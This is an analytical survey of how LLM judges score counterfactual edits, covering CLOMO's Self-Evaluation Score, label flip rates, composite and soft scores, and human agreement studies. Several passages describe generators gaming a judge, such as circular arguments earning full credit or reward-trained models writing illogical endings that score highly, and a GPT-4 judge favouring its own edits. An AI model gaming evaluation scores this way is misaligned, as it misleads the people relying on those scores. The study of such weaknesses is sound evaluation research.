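Premise *p2* now strengthens the argument. A judge that reads the original correctly will answer yes, yes and no to the three questions, so the edit gets the full point. But *p1* still strengthens the argument too, because it supports the half of the conclusion about the sign. The generator was supposed to make the argument fit *p2* instead of *p1*, but it made the argument fit both.

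Some of CLOMO's expert edits have the same fault. The conclusion of one argument is that talking to other people is enough to keep the mind sharp in old age, and the evidence is a study in which people who reported more social contact had better mental skills. Premise *p1* weakens this argument by pointing to illnesses that both dull the mind and isolate people. Premise *p2* is that the study's tests resembled mathematics problems more than conversation. The expert changed "social contact" to "social conversations" so that the difference between conversation and mathematics would matter. Even if that works, illness could still explain why people who have more conversations do better, so *p1* weakens the edited argument as much as it weakened the original. The edit therefore fails under the instructions, but SES cannot detect this.

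In the UN item, the original reason refers to the world's major powers, a group that can change, while the conclusion is about five particular countries. Premise *p1* connects the two. The expert's edit makes *p1* unnecessary by placing the burden on "the five major powers". GPT-4's edit still needs *p1*, since a new major power without a veto might not support the council's decisions. The expert did worse on *p2*. The edited argument denies that the council's decisions would favour any major power, which is hard to reconcile with a premise about bias in their favour. SES tests only *p2*, so it is more likely to reward GPT-4's edit, although only the expert's edit met the condition on *p1*.

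The judge also sees only one argument at a time and never compares the edited version with the original, so the score doesn't reflect how much the generator changed or whether it broke the rule against adding statements. A generator could discard the original and write a new argument with *p2* as its conclusion: "Sales at the bakery rose in March, so most new customers must have mentioned the lower prices." If the relation is sufficient assumption, *p2* guarantees this conclusion because the two are the same statement. For an item about weakening, the generator could write an argument that concludes the opposite of *p2*. A judge might object to such a circular argument, but the prompt has no instruction to do so. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, GPT-4 gave top marks to a similar trick.

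SES covers only part of validity and leaves out minimality and coherence, the other two properties that most graders look for. Leaving out minimality is at least consistent with how the data were made, since CLOMO's editors had no limit on the length of their changes. The missing question about *p1* is harder to defend, because it covers half of the task.

### The published scores

The 2024 version of the CLOMO paper reports an SES of 0.580 for human experts, 0.335 for GPT-3.5, 0.475 for GPT-4 and 0.680 for GPT-4o. LLaMA 2-13B, a small open model from Meta that Huang and colleagues trained further on CLOMO edits, scored 0.595. All these models are long out of date, so the figures are now mainly useful for understanding the score itself. The next table breaks down the scores by relation for the three systems in the first version of the paper.

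| | Necessary (79 items) | Sufficient (14) | Strengthen (35) | Weaken (72) | All (200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.405 | 0.143 | 0.486 | 0.222 | 0.335 |
| GPT-4 | 0.544 | 0.643 | 0.714 | 0.250 | 0.475 |
| Human experts | 0.456 | 0.500 | 0.771 | 0.639 | 0.580 |

The experts' lead over GPT-4 comes entirely from the items about weakening, where they scored a net 46 points to GPT-4's 18. On the other 128 items, GPT-4 led 77 points to 70. GPT-4 also judged the edits, including its own, and its SES verdicts agreed only moderately with those of human graders.

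The bracket in the factorised formula doesn't depend on the edit, so if the judge evaluated the originals the same way for every system, no system can score higher than the share of items on which the bracket is 1. Human experts scored 0.639 on weakening, so the bracket was 1 on at least 46 of those 72 items. GPT-4's score of 0.250 must therefore reflect how the judge evaluated its edits, not just problems evaluating the originals.

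By the same reasoning, GPT-4o's 0.680 means that a point was available on at least 136 of the 200 items, and possibly on all of them. Leaving aside items with a bracket of −1, the judge accepted between 58% and 85% of the experts' edits on the items where a point was available. The published average cannot narrow this range. The experts' 0.580 measures how often the judge approved of their edits, not how often human graders agreed with each other, so it is not a human ceiling.

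A small model scores higher than the experts, 0.595 against 0.580, but I would conclude very little from that margin alone. It amounts to three points over 200 items, and the sampling error on either score is at least 0.035.

 

It is also unclear which items the small models were tested on. Each item contributes 1, 0 or −1, so any average over 200 items is a multiple of 0.005. In the first version of the paper, the best small model, a fine-tuned LLaMA 2-7B, scored 0.633, which is not a multiple of 0.005 but equals 50/79 after rounding, and 79 is the number of necessary-assumption items. The other scores for fully fine-tuned models that are not multiples of 0.005 also match fractions of 79. Those models therefore seem to have been scored only on necessary assumptions, where the experts scored only 0.456. The later figure of 0.595 could be either 119/200 or 47/79, so it may not be comparable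 with 0.580.

Other results in the first version suggest that something other than skill can raise a model's SES. LLaMA-7B, with no extra training, scored up to 0.440, well above GPT-3.5 and close to GPT-4. LLaMA 2-13B, also without extra training, went from 0.045 to 0.430 when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Perhaps the weaker models worked *p2* into the argument and left *p1* alone, which would raise their scores, but this can only be confirmed by reading the edits.

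The prompts may also have distorted the comparison. In the sample prompts with worked examples, the same four opening examples appear under all four relations. One premise, that desiring to conform to a principle requires free will, supports an argument that moral agents need free will. The weakening prompt presents the same premise as weakening that argument, so a model that learned from these examples would have learned the wrong thing about weakening.

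### One score with two names, and its later use

The first version of the paper used the formula given above but had two names for the metric. The abstract and conclusion called it "Logic-Aware Counterfactual Score", and the section with the formula called it "Self-Evaluation Scores". Huang and colleagues settled on "decomposed Self-Evaluation Score" in the abstract of the 2024 version. The first version also gave two overall results for the human experts, 0.542 in the text and 0.580 in the table. The results by relation add up to 0.580.

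Huang and colleagues released a script that computes SES with any judge model the user names. A different judge may evaluate the original arguments differently, which changes the score, so two SES figures are comparable only if the same judge produced both. Repeating the 2024 experiments with a current judge would take little work, but it seems that nobody published a re-run or a corrected version of SES in 2025 or 2026.

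In at least one later use of the data, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) included CLOMO among 11 datasets in *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning*, listing it with 1,100 items instead of 1,000. They broke each item into causal parts and asked models to identify them, not to edit anything. The parts were an exposure (the thing that changes), covariates, a mediator (the step in between) and an outcome.

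One example is an argument that the government is responsible for higher petrol prices because its policies raised demand. Premise *p1* is that a government can be responsible for what it causes indirectly. The human edit weakens "is responsible for" to "partly leads to", which removes the need for *p1*. In the recast item, the exposure is which premise serves as the necessary assumption, and the outcome changes from full to partial responsibility.

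Yang and colleagues scored the answers by F1, which combines the share of a model's answers that are correct with the share of the reference answers it found. On CLOMO's counterfactual outcomes, GPT-5 scored 85.3 out of 100 and Llama 4 Scout scored 60.9. The models were given the correct causal parts of the original argument and the correct change, so they only had to work out the consequences. GPT-5's result cannot be compared with GPT-4o's SES of 0.680 because GPT-4o had to write a new argument.

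## What other ways are there to build the score?

SES combines yes/no answers to three narrow questions. Other scores count label changes, ask for ratings, add up several measurements or use the judge's probabilities. Each choice affects which faults a score can detect.

### Counting label flips

When an edit is supposed to change a text's label, the simplest score is the label flip rate (LFR), the share of edits after which the label differs from the original one:

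LFR = (1/N) × Σ 1[f(cᵢ) ≠ f(xᵢ)]

Here xᵢ is an original text, cᵢ is its edit, f is the model that assigns the labels and N is the number of edits. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. If 80 of 100 edits change the label, the rate is 0.80.

This formula counts any change of label, even to the wrong one. *MACRO* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports two versions. The soft flip rate is the formula above, while the hard flip rate counts an edit only if it reaches the target label. For example, if a generator has to turn a sports report into a business report and the model labels the result "politics", the edit counts towards the soft rate but not the hard one. The two rates are the same when there are only two labels.

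A flip rate takes little compute and is easy to repeat, and a copy of the original scores zero. But a complete rewrite can get full credit, and so can nonsense that happens to change the label. Some flips are also little more than noise. In *iFlip*, Wang and colleagues show a classifier alternating between "neutral" and "contradiction" over five nearly identical edits of the same pair of sentences.

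Flip rates are also hard to compare when one generator had more attempts than another. *iFlip* retries failed edits, so it reports flip@k, the share of texts for which at least one of the first k attempts flips the label. This share cannot fall as k grows. On news topics, the small open model OLMo2-7B flipped 31% of labels with one attempt under a simpler method. With *iFlip*'s retries it flipped 74%, whether or not it received written feedback. The prompts differed too, but most of the gain seems to come from trying again and stopping at the first success.

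If an LLM judge supplies the labels as a stand-in for human readers, it can also disagree with them about what has flipped.

### Asking for ratings

A rating can cover qualities that a label cannot. In *iFlip*, three LLM judges and three people rated edits of news reports from 1 to 6 on completeness (whether the edit explains the classifier's decision well enough), overall satisfaction (whether it shows how to reach a different outcome) and feasibility (whether the change is realistic). The guidelines for the human raters suggest a low feasibility rating for an edit in which Apple wins the World Cup. The table gives the average completeness ratings for *iFlip* and two other methods, based on ten edits from each.

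| Rater | CGG | FIZLE | iFlip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | 2.83 | 3.27 | 5.10 |
| Gemma3-27B | 3.4 | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 5.0 |

Every rater put *iFlip* first, but they used the scale differently. GPT-OSS-120B gave *iFlip* an average of 3.4, its highest for any method, while Gemma3-27B gave the same average to a method it rated much lower than *iFlip*. Ratings from different judges are therefore not interchangeable.

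The judge's prompt contained the original text, the edit, the classifier's prediction for each and a field called "isFlip", which stated whether the prediction had changed. A judge can hardly rate how well an edit explains a change in the prediction without knowing whether there was one, but the field also makes it easy to mark down a failed edit without reading it closely, or to overlook clumsy writing in one that worked. *iFlip* keeps revising until the label flips, so part of its lead in the ratings may just reflect its higher flip rate, which would then be counted twice.

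The same information could also inflate the agreement between judges and people. Wang and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 between them. (Like kappa, alpha corrects for chance, but it also works for rating scales and for more than two raters.) The human guidelines showed predicted labels next to the example edits. If both groups gave high marks to flips and low marks to failures, they would agree fairly well even if they disagreed about the text itself. One way to test this would be to have the judges rate the same edits again with the field hidden, and then with its value reversed.

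### Adding the parts together

A flip rate ignores minimality and a similarity measure ignores validity, so some researchers add such measurements together. The score in *MACRO* has three parts:

total = w₁ × flip + w₂ × margin + w₃ × closeness

**Flip** is 1 if the edit reaches the target label and 0 if it does not.

**Margin** gives partial credit based on the model's logits, the raw scores it computes for each label before converting them to probabilities. If the edit reaches the target label, the margin is σ(target logit − original label's logit), with both logits measured on the edited text. If it fails, the margin is σ(original label's logit before the edit − its logit after the edit), which grows as the original label's logit falls. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

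**Closeness** is 1 − (edit distance / length of the original). It is negative when the edit distance is greater than the original's length.

The table scores four candidate edits of the review "The acting was wooden, and two hours felt like four." All weights are 1, edit distance is counted in words, and the logits are invented. The target label leads by 2 in the first edit and by 4 in the third. The second edit fails, but the logit for "negative" drops by 2.

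| Edited review | Flip | Margin | Closeness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The acting was superb, and two hours felt like one. | 1 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 2.68 |
| The acting was superb, and two hours felt like four. | 0 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 1.78 |
| A joy from start to finish; I would happily go again next week. | 1 | 0.98 | −0.30 | 1.68 |
| The acting was wooden, and two hours felt like four. | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |

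The best edit scores highest by a wide margin, but the second edit, which fails, scores higher than the third, which is valid. A weighted sum, unlike the optimisation formula, lets closeness make up for a label that did not flip.

How much a strong part of the score can make up for a weak one depends on the weights. In *MACRO*, w₁ and w₃ were always 1, and w₂ ranged from 0.5 to 2 depending on the model and dataset. When w₂ is 0.5, even the unchanged review beats the valid rewrite, by 1.25 to 1.19. When w₂ is 2, the rewrite ties with the failed edit at 2.66. Totals calculated with different weights are not comparable. A single total also doesn't show whether an edit lost points for failing or for changing too much, but publishing the three parts next to it would.

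### Using probabilities instead of hard answers

An LLM computes a probability for every possible next word before it produces one. A hard score records only the answer, so it is the same whether the judge gives "yes" a probability of 0.55 or 0.95. A soft score uses the probability itself. For ratings, the soft score is the average of the possible marks, weighted by their probabilities. If a judge gives probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 to the marks 3, 4 and 5, its hard rating is 4 and its soft rating is 4.3.

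In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues had language models estimate P(True), the probability that their own proposed answer was correct. G-Eval, a 2023 method for grading generated text, weighted each possible rating by the probability the judge assigned to it.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested whether soft scores help, using four judges and two sets of paired answers in which the better answer was known. With soft scores, the judges picked the better answer more often in 92 of 120 comparisons. On RewardBench, one of the two sets, soft scores raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 84% to 88% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 72% to 79% when the judges rated each answer separately from 1 to 9 without writing out any reasoning first.

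Nearly all of this seven-point improvement came from breaking ties. Llama's hard ratings were tied for 35% of the pairs. Each tie counted as half right, while the soft score picked the right answer for 69% of those pairs. Soft scores should therefore help most when a judge has to rank edits that all look fairly good, and much less when it only has to reject the bad ones.

Using the judge's probabilities helps less when the judge reasons first. When GPT-4o wrote a short explanation before its rating, the typical spread of its probabilities on RewardBench fell from 0.103 to 0.039, on a scale from 0 to 1. Once a judge has explained a rating, it gives that rating nearly all the probability. The SES judge also reasons step by step before answering, so the probability of its final "yes" would probably be close to 0 or 1. Asking the same question several times and using the share of "yes" answers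 might be more informative, though it takes more computation.

More recent evidence also favours soft scores, at least for small judges. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) compared soft and hard ratings of summaries, dialogues, translations and other texts, and the soft ratings followed human ratings more closely in most of the valid runs. The best choice of scale was much less clear, since each of the five scales tested, from 1–3 up to 1–100, was best for at least one of the 30 combinations of dataset and judge. Neither study used counterfactual edits. Soft scores also require access to the judge's probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide.

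### Splitting a broad question into narrow ones

SES splits one judgement about an edit into three. The usual argument for splitting is that a single verdict mixes many qualities, so when two judges disagree, nobody can tell which quality they disagree on. *Prosa* (2026) adds that narrow questions are simpler to answer, whereas a broad question needs a strong judge to weigh all the qualities reliably.

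Splitting the score into specific criteria can make judges more consistent with each other. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, has a model write five to eight criteria for each question, such as an uncertainty that the answer has to acknowledge. Judges then use the same criteria for every answer to that question. When this checklist replaced free ratings on a few abstract qualities, the correlation between judges' rankings rose from 0.35 to 0.82.

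But *OpenBioRQ* left comparison with human experts to future work, and judges can agree with each other while all being wrong. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared 42 judges with human raters on texts in Indian languages. On subjective qualities, the judges agreed with each other about as much as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58% to 66% of the agreement between people. Most of this gap disappeared on the one criterion with a verifiable answer. A checklist of verifiable criteria might also bring judges closer to human raters, but a higher correlation between judges is not evidence that it does.

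Tests against known answers give mixed results. *SESSE* (2026) builds its narrow questions from cases that a judge got wrong, and on RewardBench it was competitive with models trained to evaluate text. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) compared judges that checked an answer piece by piece with judges that considered it as a whole. On QAMPARI, where answers can be long lists, judging the whole was 1.75 to 7 percentage points more accurate and used fewer words. On another dataset, checking the pieces was at least as accurate for every judge. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) found that checklists brought some judges closer to human ratings and made little difference to others. Removing certain items from a checklist improved the agreement.

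Splitting can backfire because errors accumulate across questions. If a judge answers each of three questions correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all three right only 73% of the time. A score that needs all three answers can then be less reliable than one reasonably good overall verdict. Splitting also fixes in advance what the judge will look at. A judge asked a broad question might notice that an edited argument still fits the old premise, but the SES judge never sees the two together.

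I think splitting is still better for validity in the argument setting, because each condition has a fairly definite answer and failures are easy to locate. The case for splitting coherence is weaker, because coherence depends on how the parts of a text fit together.

### The wording can decide the result

A question can be narrow and still be the wrong one to ask. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) studied explanations of why a computer system denied a request. These are closely related to counterfactual edits, because a useful explanation identifies what the person would have to change to get a different decision.

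In one example, a family applies for public housing in the United States. Its assets are above the limit, and it also owns a home it could live in. Either fact is enough for a denial. Gemma-4-12B explained the denial by saying that the family's assets were too high, which is true. But if the family reduced its assets and reapplied, it would still be denied because of the home.

The study covers seven sets of rules, some for access to computer systems and others for public benefits. Arunkumar turned each into a program that decides every possible request, so software can check exactly whether an explanation leaves the person a way out:

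1. An LLM lists the facts that the explanation gives as reasons.
2. The software holds every other fact fixed, along with what the person is asking for.
3. It checks whether any combination of new values for the listed facts would lead to approval.

An explanation passes if at least one combination works. The family's explanation fails because it lists only the assets, and no asset value leads to approval while the family owns the home. An explanation that listed both the assets and the home ownership would pass.

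The check itself is exact, but it relies on an LLM to list the facts first, and the LLM can make mistakes. When Arunkumar labelled 200 explanations by hand, the final verdict was the same for 95% of them. The check also passes explanations that list the right facts without describing a change that would work. When three small models had to give people exact changes to make, following the advice as written worked for only 59% to 64% of the explanations that passed.

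Three LLM judges then rated 2,800 explanations of denials, most of which had several independent reasons. In response to a single prompt, the judges gave each explanation three ratings from 1 to 5: whether the stated reasons were true, whether changing exactly those facts would get the request approved, and how good the explanation was overall. The AUROC columns show how well each rating separated explanations that passed the exact check from those that failed, where 0.5 is chance.

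| Judge | Rated 4 or 5 for true reasons | AUROC, true reasons | AUROC, would it work? | AUROC, overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

The low figures for true reasons do not in themselves show that the judges erred. The family's explanation does give a true reason, so it deserves a high mark on that question, even though that is not the question that matters to the family. However, the marks also barely tracked whether the explanations disclosed a true reason for the denial, with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.56, and the judges approved of nearly every explanation.

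When asked about the outcome, GPT-6 Luna came close to matching the exact check, but Qwen3.8-27B did not. The better question helped only a judge that could work out the answer, and the exact check was needed to identify that judge.

The ratings for overall quality look almost as good, partly because of the order of the questions. When GPT-6 Luna answered each question in a separate prompt, its AUROC for quality fell from 0.94 to 0.89 on the same explanations, while its AUROC for the outcome stayed at about 0.97. When the questions shared a prompt, judging whether the advice would work apparently influenced the quality rating that followed. Adding or removing an earlier question can therefore change a broad rating.

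For counterfactual edits, it is probably safest to ask directly whether the text fits the counterfactual condition. For example, "Does this ending fit a morning of rain?" is better than "Is this a good rewrite?" If asked whether the changes are sensible, a judge could say yes even when the edit fails.

### Using the score as a training reward

A score can also be used to train the generator, and then its gaps matter much more. *MACRO* uses its composite score this way. A model writes several edits of a text, the score ranks them, and the best and worst form a pair. Direct Preference Optimization then makes the model more likely to write texts like the better one and less likely to write texts like the worse one. If an edit is just a copy of the original, it automatically becomes the worse text in the pair.

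Wang and colleagues trained four open models this way on topic classification in seven languages. With the same prompt, the soft flip rate was 12.55% higher in relative terms after training, similarity to the original was 3.13% higher, and the rate of copying was 58% lower.

They also trained one model, Qwen3-8B, with parts of the score missing. Without the flip term, the edits stayed closer to the original, but validity dropped by about 12 percentage points. Without the closeness term, validity rose, but the model made excessively large changes.

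None of the three terms measures coherence. The trained models' edits were more predictable to another language model, which is a common measure of fluency, but predictable text can still make no sense. There was no human evaluation. Adding the edits to a classifier's training data raised its accuracy by 0.6 percentage points on one dataset and 0.4 on the other. The edits were evidently of some use, but with gains this small, many of them could still be strange.

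Story rewriting has no classifier to check the result, so Liu, Muston and colleagues (2026), in *Retell, Reward, Repeat*, used LLM judges to supply the reward. They first collected 200 rewritten stories from the TimeTravel task, a quarter written by people and the rest by three LLMs. Without knowing who had written each story, three of the paper's authors rated it from 1 to 3 on whether it was logical, rationally connected and as complete as the original. They also marked up to five stages in the plot: a stable situation, a disruption, someone recognising it, an attempt to resolve it and a new stable situation. A story's "narrativity" score, from 1 to 5, depends on how many of these stages it contains.

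The researchers describe their judge as aligned with human annotation. They chose it by comparing three existing judges with the median human rating and keeping the best, and did not train it to agree with people. The chosen judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had an average rank correlation of 0.44 with the median of the three annotators, while each annotator's correlation with the median of the other two averaged 0.40. The comparison slightly favours Gemini, because a median of three ratings is less noisy than a median of two, but its agreement was at least in the human range.

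Two weaker judges, Selene and Prometheus, provided the rewards, and Gemini was kept for the final evaluation. If the same judge had done both, the generator could have learned to exploit that judge's mistakes, and its evaluation score would have risen without its endings getting better. In training, the generator wrote 16 endings for each story, and the endings with above-average rewards became more likely.

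The table shows Gemini's ratings of Llama-3.1-8B after training with different rewards. "Overall" is the lowest of a story's three ratings for logic, rational connection and completeness, averaged over the test stories.

| Reward | Logic | Completeness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.735 | 2.528 | 2.080 |
| Selene's narrativity score | 2.785 | 2.740 | 2.554 |
| Selene's overall rating | 1.820 | 2.779 | 1.761 |
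| ROUGE-L overlap with human endings | 2.007 | 2.938 | 1.952 |
| Human-written endings, for comparison | 2.884 | 2.933 | 2.811 |

Training with Selene's narrativity score as the reward improved the stories. An annotator who did not know which model wrote each story also preferred them to those of a model trained on human endings, for 72% of 50 prompts. Training with Selene's overall rating as the reward made the stories much less logical. This is likely because, in the earlier comparison with people, Selene's logic ratings had almost no correlation with human ratings (−0.05), whereas its narrativity scores had a correlation of 0.39.

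Training on even the successful reward, narrativity, could produce an illogical ending. In one story, a plane crash kills everyone on board, including Kimmy, who was travelling to Paris. After training, Qwen-3-8B wrote that Kimmy "miraculously" survived, explored Paris and wrote a tribute to her classmates. Gemini gave this ending the highest score for narrativity and the lowest for logic. A survivor can recognise the disaster and try to recover from it, which gives the story more plot stages than a funeral would.

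The reward also didn't measure whether edits were minimal. Qwen-3-8B's BLEU-4 overlap with the human endings fell from 0.572 to 0.003 during training, which suggests that the model had stopped editing the old endings and was writing new ones.

Grading finished edits doesn't affect how often a generator makes a fault that the judge overlooks, but training the generator on the judge's scores can. If the fault makes a high score easier to reach, edits containing it will win more comparisons, and the generator will produce more of them. For example, SES doesn't check whether the old premise still fits, so a generator trained on it could learn to repeat the bakery trick of adding "and the lower prices".

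## How closely do judges of edits agree with people?

Researchers have compared LLM judges with people on several kinds of counterfactual edits and explanations. In some comparisons the judge agrees with people as well as another person does, while in others it does no better than a judge that approves everything. The judges differ in ability, but the comparisons also differ in their questions, human raters and ways of counting agreement.

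In most of these studies, the model and a person answer the same question about a text, such as whether an edit changed a reviewer's opinion, and either can be wrong. In others, the model predicts how highly people will rate something, so the human ratings are correct by definition.

### The check on the Self-Evaluation Score

Huang and colleagues took 50 random items from CLOMO's test set and had GPT-4 edit the arguments. Experts in argumentation marked each edit as good or bad, and GPT-4 scored the same edits with SES. Kappa was 0.4391 between SES and the experts, compared with 0.6785 between the experts themselves, which is the human ceiling here.

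Rearranging the formula for kappa turns these figures into raw agreement:

p_o = p_e + κ × (1 − p_e)

If yes and no are equally common, chance agreement (p_e) is 0.5, and raw agreement is about 72% between SES and an expert and 84% between two experts. On 50 edits, SES and an expert would disagree about 14 times, and two experts about 8 times.

The paper does not report how many edits the experts approved, but this hardly affects the 72%. GPT-4's average SES on the full test set was 0.475, so as judge it gave its edits the point about half the time. When one rater approves about half the edits, chance agreement is close to 50% however many the other approves. The experts' 84% is less certain. If they approved 80% of the edits, their raw agreement would be about 90%, which would widen the gap between the two figures.

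Huang and colleagues call the score a "safe reference" and an aid for human graders. That seems fair if a person still reads the edits. But they also conclude that SES can make evaluation more efficient, and they rank models by it without human graders. For that purpose, 72% is rather low. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects 28% of good edits and wrongly accepts 28% of bad ones. A system with 60% good edits would then score about 54%, and a system with 50% good edits would score 50%. The ten-point lead would shrink to about four points, which is less than the sampling error of the difference on 200 items. Kappa is also imprecise when estimated from only 50 edits.

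The comparison doesn't show why SES and the experts disagreed. GPT-4 may have misjudged the edit or misread the original argument, or an expert may have rejected an edit because the old premise still fitted. All 50 edits came from GPT-4, so the test can't show whether SES is biased toward some generators. The abstract describes SES as aligning well with "human preference", but the experts judged each edit separately rather than choosing between edits.

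### Judges that agree with a wrong label

In 2024, Nguyen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate, on a scale from 1 to 4, whether edits written by people matched a given target label. They supplied the correct label for one set of edits and a wrong label for the other. In the table, a score of 3 or 4 counts as acceptance. In the inference task, the label states whether a second sentence (the hypothesis) follows from the first (the premise), contradicts it or does neither.

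| Judge and task | Accepted the correct label | Accepted a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, film reviews | 96.4% | 22.6% |
| GPT-3.5, inference, edited premise | 99.4% | 94.4% |
| GPT-3.5, inference, edited hypothesis | 98.6% | 96.5% |
| GPT-4, film reviews | 92.5% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4, inference, edited premise | 87.7% | 40.5% |
| GPT-4, inference, edited hypothesis | 95.5% | 42.1% |

GPT-3.5 accepted nearly every label on inference, so it could not serve as a judge there. GPT-4 judged film reviews very well but accepted about 40% of the wrong labels on inference. The three inference labels are mutually exclusive, so if the same edits were tested with both correct and wrong labels, GPT-4 must have accepted two conflicting labels for at least 28% of the edited premises and 37% of the edited hypotheses.

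The researchers attribute this to a tendency to agree with whatever answer the prompt supplies. When they asked GPT-4 to choose one of the three labels itself, it chose the human label for 59% of the edited premises and 76% of the edited hypotheses. The people who wrote the edits may have made some of the remaining errors, since a separate classifier also assigned the target label to only 59% of the human-edited premises.

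GPT-4 was worse at noticing unnecessary changes than at noticing label flips. Across the generators in the study, its scores for avoiding unnecessary changes correlated with measured closeness to the original text at 0.18 on film reviews, 0.60 on natural language inference and 0.10 on hate speech. Its scores for label flips correlated with a classifier's flip rate at 0.86, 0.92 and 0.30, respectively. Each correlation was calculated from only a handful of generators.

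The researchers also reread 14 film reviews for which GPT-4 had rated its own edit above a human expert's on all three of its scales, and they disagreed with its marks on 12 of them. GPT-4's edits had changed parts of the reviews unnecessarily and altered or removed references to things like torture and sex. The researchers suspected that GPT-4 preferred its own versions because they lacked such content. They chose these cases because the marks looked suspicious, so 12 out of 14 isn't GPT-4's general error rate.

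### Did the reviewer's opinion change?

A much newer test uses a stronger human benchmark. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, needed edits that change one thing in a text and leave another alone, such as an edit that reverses a diner's opinion of the food but not of the service. Two LLM judges filtered the edits. They saw each original and its edit in random order and were not told which was which or what was supposed to change, so they could not simply agree with a suggested answer.

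Klein checked the judges on CEBaB, a set of restaurant reviews with edits written by online workers. Five other workers had labelled the opinion of the food and the service in every version as positive, negative or not mentioned. Klein used 529 pairs of an original and an edit. The edit had failed in 89 of them, according to the majority of the workers. Klein deliberately included extra failures because it is hard to assess a judge on a test with hardly any bad edits.

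OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b agreed with the majority of the workers in 92% of pairs on whether the opinion of the food or the service had stayed the same. A single worker agreed with the majority of the other four in 90% to 91% of pairs, so the judge did about as well as a person. The comparison slightly favours the judge, as it did with Gemini's story ratings, because the judge was compared with five workers instead of four. Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, agreed with the workers in only 77% to 84% of pairs, mostly because it reported changes that they had not seen.

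For the final filter, Klein accepted an edit only if both judges found that the right opinion had changed and the other had not, with no major change of meaning elsewhere and no loss of fluency. Of the accepted edits, 94% were correct by the human labels. The published rates imply roughly these counts:

| | Correct by human labels | Failed by human labels |
|---|---|---|
| **Both judges accepted** | 220 | 14 |
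| **At least one judge rejected** | 220 | 75 |

The filter removed 84% of the failed edits but also half of the correct ones. Its verdicts matched the human labels on only 56% of the pairs, with a kappa of about 0.18, while accepting every edit would have matched them on 83%. Some of the rejected edits may have had faults the human labels don't cover, such as clumsy wording.

A strict filter like this suits anyone who wants clean data and can do without the good edits it discards. It would be a poor way to score a generator, because it would give these edits a success rate of 44%, compared with 83% by the human labels.

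### Planting errors on purpose

CEBaB is the only one of Klein's datasets with human labels for every version. For two others, one of Amazon reviews and one of short biographies of surgeons and nurses, Klein took edits that both judges had accepted, planted a known error in each and had the judges grade them again. The original edits added or removed a negation or a first-person reference in the reviews, and swapped the person's gender in the biographies. The table shows how often both judges still accepted the edit. Each figure is based on 50 edits.

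| Planted error | Reviews, negation | Reviews, first person | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 92% | 94% |
| Opinion reversed | 6% | 8% | – |
| Occupation changed | – | – | 0% |
| Opinion made stronger or weaker | 16% | 18% | – |
| Text garbled | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Gender cues mixed | – | – | 18% |
| Minor fact changed | 70% | 88% | 52% |

The judges caught nearly all the reversed opinions, and the few they missed were mostly in mixed reviews where the planted phrase reversed only one point. They accepted most of the changed facts, partly because the filter's instructions allow minor changes of meaning and some of the planted changes were trivial. Anyone who needs an edit to preserve a text's facts would have to ask the judges about them explicitly.

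Which judge was better depended on the type of error. On its own, gpt-oss-120b accepted 58% to 68% of the edits that made an opinion stronger or weaker, while Qwen3.8-27B, the Qwen judge for these reviews, accepted 18%. A strict judge can catch errors that a more lenient one misses, even if it often disagrees with people.

Planted errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones. Klein had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 reread 100 of the accepted Amazon edits without seeing the earlier verdicts. They marked 12% to 22% of the negation edits as wrong, typically because a weaker phrase had replaced a strong one, as when "one-of-a-kind" became "not ordinary". The two models agreed on only 73% of the edits, and their verdicts can differ from people's, so the true error rate is unknown.

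### Predicting how people will rate an explanation

Domnich, Välja and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, studied explanations that, like those in Arunkumar's study, should show how to get a different outcome. In one scenario, a 31-year-old has an increased risk of diabetes, and the explanation is that they would need to lower their glucose from 173 to 130 and raise their insulin from 160 to 181.

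The researchers wrote 30 scenarios, and 206 people rated each explanation on eight qualities: overall satisfaction, feasibility, consistency, completeness, trust, understandability, fairness and complexity. After excluding ten careless respondents, they averaged the ratings and sorted the averages into low, medium and high. LLMs then predicted the category of each average. GPT-4 did best without fine-tuning (further training on some of the ratings) and was right 63% of the time. The best fine-tuned models reached 85%.

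The 85% comes from a test whose scenarios also appeared in the training data, paired with other qualities. A model could therefore learn that people disliked a particular explanation and use that to guess its rating on the unseen quality. The guess would often be right, because ratings of most qualities rose and fell together. The researchers also ran a stricter test with six scenarios that the models had never seen.

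| Model | Scenarios also in training: untrained | Scenarios also in training: fine-tuned | New scenarios: untrained | New scenarios: fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 48% | 80% | 45% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 85% | 50% | 74% |
| Llama 3 70B | 57% | 85% | 59% | 81% |
| GPT-4 | 63% | – | 58% | – |

Most of the improvement from fine-tuning carries over to new scenarios, though Llama 3.1 8B loses 11 points on them. Each test has only 48 items, so a single item changes the score by about two points, and six scenarios is a small number to generalise from.

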